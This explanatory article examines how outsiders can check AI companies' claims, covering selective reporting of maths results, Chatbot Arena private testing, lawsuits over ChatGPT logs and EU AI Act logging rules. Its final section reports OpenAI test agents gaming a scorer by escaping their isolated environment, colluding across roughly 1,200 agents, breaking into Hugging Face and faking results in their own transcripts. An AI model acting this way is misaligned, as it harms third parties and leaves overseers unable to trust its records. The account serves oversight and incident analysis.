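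Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, welcomed the collection's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, but did not know whether anyone understood it yet, 72news.ru reported in late November.

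By then about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The rest depend on human readers to check them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious.

Outsiders can do even less when a company withholds its proof. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in the strict sense mathematicians require. Proving this is part of another Millennium problem. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

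### How repeated attempts weaken a success

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. These failures affect what a correct theorem shows about the model, though not whether the theorem is correct.

A model that succeeds in 5% of runs will succeed at least once in 64% of batches of 20 runs, by the same formula as for refusals, and in 95% of batches of 60 (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Compare it with a far stronger model that succeeds in 60% of runs, and suppose the company announces a success whenever it gets one:

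| Runs made | Weak model has a success to announce | Strong model has a success to announce | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| 20 | 64% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 60 | 95% | over 99.9% | 1.05 |

If the company made one run, a success is 12 times as likely from the strong model, so the announcement is good evidence that the model is strong. If it made 60, either model would almost always have produced at least one success, so the announcement is almost no evidence of which model the company has. An outsider who doesn't know the number of runs can't tell which row applies.

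The cost of a result also depends on how many attempts failed. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results from an unreleased model, and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. In a blog post that day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If the model solved one problem in 20, each result cost up to $40,000. OpenAI's October release was better in this respect because it gave the total number of problems, about 4,000.

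Without a proof checker, selection can also let errors in. Suppose a model gets 4,000 problems, solves 400 and writes a wrong proof for each of the other 3,600. A reviewer accepts all the right proofs and, by mistake, only 1% of the wrong ones. The company then publishes 436 results, of which 36, or about one in twelve, are wrong.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Selection has a measurable effect on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time.

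Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected random contests from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models that companies were testing under aliases. They found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. The site let a company test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one it preferred.

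Each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked, so the best of several scores is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the site they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. A company could still have published the 1,069 and dropped the 1,052. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

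The advantage grows with the number of variants. If Meta's 27 had been identical, with the same margins of error (read as 95% intervals), the best would on average have scored about 22 points above its true level. Real variants also differ in quality, which gives a company more to choose from. The paper's simulations show larger gains, but it reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. New votes after a model's release should gradually remove the part of the gain that was due to luck.

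Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this. It also acknowledges valid reasons for private testing, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release. In December 2024, after Singh and colleagues had asked about unequal treatment, the site's organisers published a policy promising to show models to visitors at a consistent rate. The researchers still found large differences in early 2025. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for models from the small company Reka.

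The paper also points out that nothing guaranteed the model version on the leaderboard was the one the company later offered to customers.

### What First Proof could control

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set a test for language models in which they, not the companies, chose the problems. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from the group's own research that they had solved but not published. They uploaded their encrypted answers on 5 February, and the answers became readable on the 13th. Daniel Spielman, one of the group, told Scientific American that company employees write almost all the papers about using language models for mathematics, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

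Under this design, a model could not have memorised the answers from published work, and a company could not pick only the questions that suited its model. The encrypted answers also worked much like a commitment, since the mathematicians could not revise them after seeing the entries.

OpenAI entered First Proof with an internal model that it was still training. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company says at least five of its ten attempts have a high chance of being correct. It initially thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Without that outside review, OpenAI might still count the answer as a success.

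According to siliconreckoner in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the rules barred human mathematical input. According to OpenAI's post, staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. They also asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

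This is a fairly candid account, but the organisers could not check it. Nature reported that they did not officially verify the results of that round and had no independent way of knowing whether people had helped the models. A company could have made 60 attempts at each question and submitted one.

### Ways to check how a result came about

A company could register its attempts in advance by publishing a commitment to its list of problems, the model's weights, the prompts, the number of runs and the rule for counting a success. Afterwards it would reveal everything, including the failures. If OpenAI had done this for its 4,000 problems, outsiders could now confirm that it had not trimmed the list. But a company could still solve a problem privately before registering it, or register several plans and reveal only one. Fresh questions like First Proof's limit how early a company can start,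 but they don't limit how many times it tries after that.

Registration is easier to enforce on a leaderboard because the organisers see every submission. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish all scores permanently, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Outsiders would then rely on the organisers' count of variants instead of each company's.

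Full transcripts, like those Anthropic published for the zeta result, let outsiders examine the prompts and look for human help. But the holder could edit them or leave out other sessions, and they can take a long time to read. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 190 eight-hour days to read 31 million tokens. OpenAI's reasoning summaries are quicker to read, but they don't show what the company left out.

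The most direct remedy is for someone else to run the model. According to Nature, the organisers of First Proof ran the models themselves in its second round. They gave the models ten new, unpublished problems to work on without human help, and 30 mathematicians judged the answers. Because the organisers typed the prompts and counted the attempts, a company could not secretly help its model or discard bad runs.

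Test organisers can only run the models that companies let them use, and a company may keep its strongest internal model out of the test. If organisers query a model through the company's servers, they can't tell which weights are producing the answers unless the company supplies a cryptographic proof. The company may also see the questions, in which case they are no longer fresh for the next test.

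## Courts and regulators that compel a party to show its records

A court, unlike the organisers of First Proof, can obtain a company's records without its consent. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*, and a judge can order a reluctant party to comply. Regulators in the European Union have gained some similar powers. Courts and regulators can give outsiders access to logs that no company would volunteer, but only if somebody kept the logs and they are not legally protected.

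### The failed prompts in Tremblay v. OpenAI

In 2023 the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors sued OpenAI in federal court in northern California for training ChatGPT on their books without permission. Before suing, their side had asked ChatGPT about the books. The plaintiffs argued that the accuracy of its summaries proved OpenAI had copied the books, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025).

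OpenAI asked for the accounts, prompts and outputs from all of these tests. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2024), this included outputs that did not reproduce or summarise the books. The authors agreed to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the examples in their complaint, but refused the rest. They were therefore the party holding the records, even though the system belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI may have had its own copies of the conversations, but it would have needed the account details to find them.

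The failed attempts matter because ChatGPT could have learned a novel's plot from the novel or from reviews of it, so an accurate summary is ambiguous evidence. Ten good summaries from 12 attempts would suggest that ChatGPT knows the books well, but ten from 500 would weaken the case that it learned from the full text. OpenAI said the authors had offered only "cherry-picked results", Bloomberg Law reported.

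The dispute concerned *work product*, the material that lawyers prepare for a case, which US law generally protects from the other side. A party can lose this protection by using the material in its own case. On 24 June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman held that the authors had lost it by putting a large part of their test results in the complaint, and ordered them to produce the rest. Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock, lawyers at Duane Morris, took the ruling to mean that plaintiffs who rely on selected results cannot withhold the negative ones or the account settings behind them.

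District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order on 8 August. An opponent can obtain facts that a lawyer has gathered by showing a substantial need for them, but can almost never obtain the lawyer's opinions. The judge treated the prompts as opinions because they were "queries crafted by counsel" and reflected the lawyers' ideas about how to interrogate ChatGPT, according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024). She also held that quoting some results in the complaint did not waive protection for the others. *After Dismissing UCL Claim, Judge Relieves Plaintiffs Of ChatGPT Discovery* (Mealey's, 2024) reports that the material's relevance to the case was not enough to override the protection.

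This rule makes sense because an opponent could learn from a list of failed prompts what the lawyers suspected, the order in which they tried things and which theories they gave up. If lawyers had to disclose such lists, they might test less or avoid keeping records of their tests.

But the rule makes it hard to prove that a system did *not* say something. The best evidence would be a complete record of the times someone asked and did not get the alleged output, but the party that has this record may now keep it private. OpenAI could run its own tests, but its lawyers could be just as selective and disclose only the failures. The court would then see the authors' successful attempts and OpenAI's failed ones, and could not tell from either how often ChatGPT could summarise the books when the authors tested it.

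The Tremblay ruling doesn't bind other courts, but Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) finds that in a handful of recent cases, whether a party had to disclose its prompts also depended on whether they were work product. In one 2026 case, a company demanded its opponent's ChatGPT prompts and outputs directly from OpenAI rather than from him. The judge blocked the demand, and the company plans to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*.

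### Saving the chats that users deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 (The New York Times v. OpenAI), and other news organisations later joined the case. They object to OpenAI training on their articles and to ChatGPT reproducing the articles in its answers. The second claim depends on what ChatGPT told its users, and OpenAI holds the logs of those conversations.

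Some of the logs were disappearing because OpenAI deleted temporary chats and any conversation the user deleted. The newspapers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their conversations. Suppose 100 in every million conversations reproduce an article, and users delete 60% of those but only 10% of the rest. Even if nobody at OpenAI alters the logs, the rate among the surviving conversations falls from 100 per million to about 44 per million.

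On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to hundreds of millions of users. It also said there was not "a single piece of evidence" that infringing users deleted more of their chats, according to a news report reposted by SoylentNews. The company denied destroying any data because of the lawsuit. Wang refused to reconsider and District Judge Sidney Stein refused to overrule her, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. In October 2025, the court stopped requiring OpenAI to preserve most new chats, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

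OpenAI was right that evidence was lacking, but nobody could have produced any before the order because the deleted chats were gone. Once OpenAI had to save deleted chats, someone could at least compare them with retained ones. The order could not recover chats deleted in the 16 months between the lawsuit and May 2025.

### Choosing 20 million conversations

OpenAI has tens of billions of logged conversations, which it compresses for storage. It said that only limited information, such as the date, stays searchable, so finding every mention of The New York Times would mean decompressing billions of files. The two sides agreed to use a sample. The newspapers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the newspapers eventually accepted.

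The newspapers' expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works. A random sample of 20 million would therefore contain between 200 and 1,200 relevant conversations. With 200, chance could move the count by about 14% in either direction, so the sample is precise enough to estimate an overall rate. It is much less useful for a small newspaper, because one that accounted for 1% of the relevant conversations would have only 2 to 12 in the sample.

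In August 2025 the newspapers gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations they had picked, which stopped OpenAI from choosing favourable ones. But the newspapers had picked from a list of dates and similar details that OpenAI supplied, so their sample could represent only the conversations on that list.

The sides then disagreed about how much of the sample the newspapers could read. OpenAI (2025) argued in a December court brief that it should search the sample for relevant conversations and hand over only those. It would search using keywords and *n-gram matching*, which looks for runs of n consecutive words that also appear in an article. For the other 99.99% or more, OpenAI would use automatic classifiers to report what kinds of things people used ChatGPT for, without revealing the conversations.

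OpenAI's best argument was about the privacy of the people who wrote those conversations, who had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. The company was *de-identifying* the logs by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers, but this leaves in medical details, trading strategies and confidential source code. Such details can also identify someone when combined. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also pointed out that Wang had let the Times withhold logs of its own staff's use of an AI tool when the newspaper cited the same kind of private material.

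The newspapers had a strong argument too. OpenAI's defence relies partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news articles, so the unrelated conversations are also evidence. The newspapers also wanted to study how often ChatGPT made up stories and attributed them to the newspapers. If OpenAI ran the searches, the newspapers would see only the results and couldn't check for relevant conversations that the searches missed. An n-gram search for "the mayor resigned on Tuesday after" would not find "the mayor quit this week following", even if ChatGPT had paraphrased the whole article that way.

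Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample. She relied on three protections: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a court order limiting how the parties could use the material, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 and agreed that she did not have to let OpenAI search the sample first, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports.

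De-identification protects users, but it also means the holder edits the record before outsiders see it. News articles are full of names, and if the software removes "Smith" from a reply that copied "Mayor Smith resigned on Tuesday after", a search for that six-word phrase fails. The newspapers can't tell from the edited text alone whether a gap is a removed name or something else. If OpenAI had committed to its original logs before the dispute, a neutral expert with access to them could confirm that they had not changed and compare the edited copies with them.

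In March 2026, Wang agreed with the newspapers on how to protect users' privacy and ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) published the ruling. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Logs made with the filter show what users received, but they may be weak evidence of what the model would have produced without it.

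### How the Times got its examples

Exhibit J of the Times's complaint contains examples of ChatGPT producing text copied from the newspaper's articles. OpenAI accused the Times of "prompt hacking" to get them and said in a 2024 filing that getting them had taken tens of thousands of attempts. The Times disputed the accusation. In March 2026 OpenAI asked Wang for the prompts and outputs used to make the exhibit, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Tremblay raised the same question in a different court.

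The failed attempts matter more for some of the things the Times might want to prove than for others. Picking the best of many attempts can't explain a long word-for-word copy. Even if a model that had never seen an article had a one in ten chance of guessing each next word, it would reproduce 100 words in a row about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. One such passage is strong evidence that the model learned from the article or that someone put the text in the prompt. One reason to want the prompts is to check for the second possibility.

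OpenAI's objection is much stronger against the claim that ChatGPT does this often, or that readers use it instead of subscribing. If 100 examples took 20,000 attempts, the success rate was 0.5%, and ordinary readers don't usually type in the opening of an article and ask for the rest. Real users' logs are better evidence of this than either side's tests, so the newspapers' demand for them was reasonable.

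### What the EU's AI Act requires companies to log

A US court usually gets involved after a dispute has begun, when some records may already be gone. The European Union's AI Act is meant to make companies create certain records in advance. Its logging rules apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. They generally don't cover ordinary chatbot conversations. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

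Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after its sale and supervise its operation. The Act doesn't require the log to include each question and answer, so the company that builds the system has considerable freedom to decide what to record. For example, a CV-screening tool might log the time, the software version and each applicant's score, but not the hidden instructions its language model was given for scoring. An applicant's lawyer could then establish the score from the log, but would need other evidence of the instructions.

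The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must record at least when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. They don't have to record input that led to no match. If the police say they searched for a suspect and found nothing, the required log would show when the system was used, but not necessarily whose face they searched for.

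Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it each to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise. A rejected applicant who complains after seven months may find that the log has been lawfully deleted. National authorities can demand access to a provider's logs under Article 21.

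None of these articles requires numbered entries, published hashes or a copy held by an independent party. If a provider deletes one applicant's record, an inspector reading the remaining log may see nothing wrong. The inspector is more likely to notice the deletion if the employer kept its own copy of the log, since the two copies would differ. A rejection email that matches no entry could also reveal it. But the Act doesn't guarantee that a second copy exists, and an event the system never recorded would be missing from both.

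### The Commission's access to general-purpose models

Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documents that a provider must keep and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer.

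The provider still searches its own files and writes the answer. If the Commission asks for all internal tests in which a model helped with a cyberattack, and the provider sends 40 reports, the Commission needs another way to find out whether any are missing. The required documentation describes the model and how the provider tested it, and for the most capable models it also covers serious incidents. It does not include a complete record of what users asked and what the model replied.

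Article 92 also lets the Commission's AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. If a provider reports that its model refuses certain requests, the AI Office can therefore try those requests itself instead of relying on the provider's tests.

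Testing the model directly is better than reading reports about it, but a later test can't establish what the model told a particular user six months earlier. Access to the source code and servers, not just an interface, would help the Commission confirm that it is testing the model customers use.

### Penalties for hiding or losing records

The law can make it risky to remove a record even if outsiders can't detect every missing entry. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. The court must first find that nobody can restore or replace the records, and that the party had a duty to preserve them, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and intended to keep the other side from using them.

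The newspapers are trying to use this rule against OpenAI. *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), filed by The New York Times on 9 July, asks the court to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of output logs. It also asks the court to find that the logs show substantial and systematic copying of news articles, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. If the court agrees, OpenAI would be about as badly off as if it had produced incriminating logs.

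US procedure lets a party question a company under oath through a representative whom the company chooses and must prepare. OpenAI sent an employee, Vinnie Monaco, to answer questions about ChatGPT reproducing articles and about a related internal project called Giraffe. In *Judge Wang order on more Monaco 30b6 deposition*, Wang (2026) found that Monaco was not sufficiently prepared and that the pattern of objections and his answers had frustrated the questioning. She therefore granted the request for more discovery.

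According to the newspapers, Monaco's second session in April revealed that OpenAI had misled them for two years about its ability to search its logs and training data. The public version of their motion blacks out what he admitted, reports Crane-Newman in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*. She writes for the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement to the Los Angeles Times (*OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August it told the court that the newspapers had mischaracterised events and based their motion on routine practices, according to Mealey's (*OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The public can't judge who is right without the redacted testimony. In early November the parties were still waiting for the court to rule, without a trial, on whether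 OpenAI's training was lawful, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

Rule 37(e) applies only to records that a party should have kept because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable. An AI company that routinely deletes all its logs after 30 days, before anyone threatens to sue, has not violated the rule. A company that expects its logs to be embarrassing therefore has a reason to delete them quickly, and it can truthfully say that this protects its users' privacy.

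Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it gives the Commission incomplete or misleading information or refuses access to the model. The same ceiling generally applies to a company that fails to keep the logs of a high-risk system. If the company gives a national authority misleading information about that system, the ceiling is 1% or €7.5 million.

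Whether such fines deter a company depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose disclosing a bad record would cost a company €30 million, and it has a one in ten chance of being caught if it hides it. If caught, it loses the €30 million anyway and also pays the fine. A company that cares only about money would hide the record unless the fine exceeded €270 million, because 0.1 × (30 + 270) = 30. Under the 3% ceiling, the Commission could impose a fine that large only on a company with a turnover above €9 billion. If the chance of being caught rose to one in two, a fine of just over €30 million would be enough, which the Commission could impose on any company with a turnover of just over €1 billion or more.

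## The Hugging Face break-in: investigators working from OpenAI's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI held most of the records of the agents' actions, and it let three outside researchers read many of them without a court order. Hugging Face had its own evidence, so outsiders could, unusually, compare OpenAI's account with records OpenAI did not control.

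### Who found out when

The attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and blamed "an autonomous AI agent system", according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents were attacking the company's own systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison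 (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as when OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs in its own records. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to agents using a software server as an improvised message board during an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

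On 26 August, OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a joint one. In the joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

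### Which records the investigators received

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could interview staff and request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so the investigation relied on logs that OpenAI found for them.

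OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working out what to do. OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also supplied 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files.

The investigators used the board to test whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI searched again and found six, then ran a larger test and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Without the board, the investigators might not have known that most of the evidence was missing.

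The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting it would take substantial time. After the test, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that came from either of the two models involved and mentioned the main message board. The investigators repeated their test on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely author, leaving one unexplained.

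Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. The test alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one failure in 100, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%. Many transcripts had pieces missing, so they estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of what those agents did on the board.

This kind of test is good at finding large gaps. If agents with missing transcripts had written 10% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include some of those messages. But an agent that wrote 50 of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages would have only about an 8% chance of appearing in the sample, and an agent that never wrote on the board could not be found at all. OpenAI also supplied both records, so it could have removed an agent's transcript together with its messages, though nothing in either report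 suggests that it did. A company could delete matching pairs from the refusal log proposed after the Grok scandal in much the same way.

### What they could not check

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software server with one that lacked the old messages. They had to take OpenAI's word that nothing critical was missing from the days in between. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, so some of those messages may still exist.

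OpenAI also attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. But the transcripts did not include times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, and OpenAI supplied 20 exact times to let them check the method. Most estimates were accurate to within minutes, although some could be off by hours.

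The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, and said this could take weeks or months.

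Six days was also too short for the investigators to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. It searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and picked out passages for them to inspect. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The resulting analysis was well over a thousand pages long, and they could check only some of it.

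GPT-5.6 Sol missed a large amount of data while preparing one draft figure, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It was also the second model involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had.

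### Agents that faked their own logs

In this case the agents altered the holder's records, though the usual worry is that the holder might. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks honestly, so they looked for ways to make it appear that they had.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked results. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. The investigators could not rule out subtler fakes. They also could not rule out that agents had altered the message board, because some had gained administrator access by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board.

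OpenAI says in its report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the transcripts it gave the investigators. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address it.

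Publishing a hash of each log entry when it was written would not have solved this problem, because the entry already contained the false result.

### What the agents wanted

Both reports describe the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test, and neither found much evidence that the agents were trying to hide from people. The reports differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face also believes they were looking for solutions, according to the technical timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

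The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts. When the model had to name one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or past attempts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

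Their reading has a stronger argument behind it than those percentages. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string called a *flag*. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they did not submit them because they thought the scorer would reject flags obtained that way. Many had also been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so there was no honest solution for them to steal. They thought they still needed a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI was not running the check they feared, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

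Hugging Face's records can show that an agent downloaded a private file of test material, but not why. An agent looking for answers and one looking for clues about the scorer would download the same file. Only the agents' chains of thought help distinguish the two, and OpenAI holds those, though they include only the reasons an agent wrote down.

### What Hugging Face could confirm

Hugging Face had no reason to shield OpenAI, but it did have a reason to make its own security look good. Its account is therefore more reliable on whose agents attacked it than on how well it responded.

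Some of Hugging Face's evidence came from outside its own servers. As Schneier's quotation shows, it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs that the attackers had left on a code sandbox, a separate computing environment they used during the attack. OpenAI's agents therefore produced much of this record too, and might have tampered with it, but OpenAI did not choose what Hugging Face could see.

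The table compares the main claims with the evidence each company had.

| Claim | Evidence from Hugging Face | Evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face | Its announcement of 16 July | Transcripts |
| The agents were OpenAI's | An OpenAI server's name, the outside account and two replaced credentials | Transcripts and the files on the outside account |
| Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July | Its own account of the response | Transcripts of agents finding that their credentials no longer worked |
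| About 1,200 agents communicated and 700 attacked | None | Message board and transcripts |
| An internal research model did most of it | None | Transcripts and OpenAI's statements about the model |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | None | Chains of thought |

The first two rows are the most reliable, because Hugging Face had announced the attack and replaced the credentials before either company knew of the connection. The two companies shared information from 20 July, so later agreement between them is weaker evidence. The last three rows come entirely from OpenAI's records. Hugging Face could count hostile actions, but 700 agents making 25 requests each can look much like one agent making 17,500.

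Hugging Face could also resolve some disagreements between the reports. Wijk and colleagues write that on 10 July an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent found 14 at about the same time. Hugging Face issued the credentials, so it could check which ones worked that day and which were used.

### Who could change the report

OpenAI did not pay METR for the investigation. It agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI gave feedback or made redactions in four rounds between 2 and 24 August.

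The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. Citing its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 word for word, and they had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The published report marks paraphrases and many of the cuts, and a statement at the front says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can see roughly where material is missing, but have to trust the investigators' judgment that it did not matter.

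OpenAI's comments also led to changes in emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their edits, but they stand by their conclusions. The report still includes the finding about faked transcripts, which does not fit easily with OpenAI's own account. This suggests that the company did not remove everything inconvenient.

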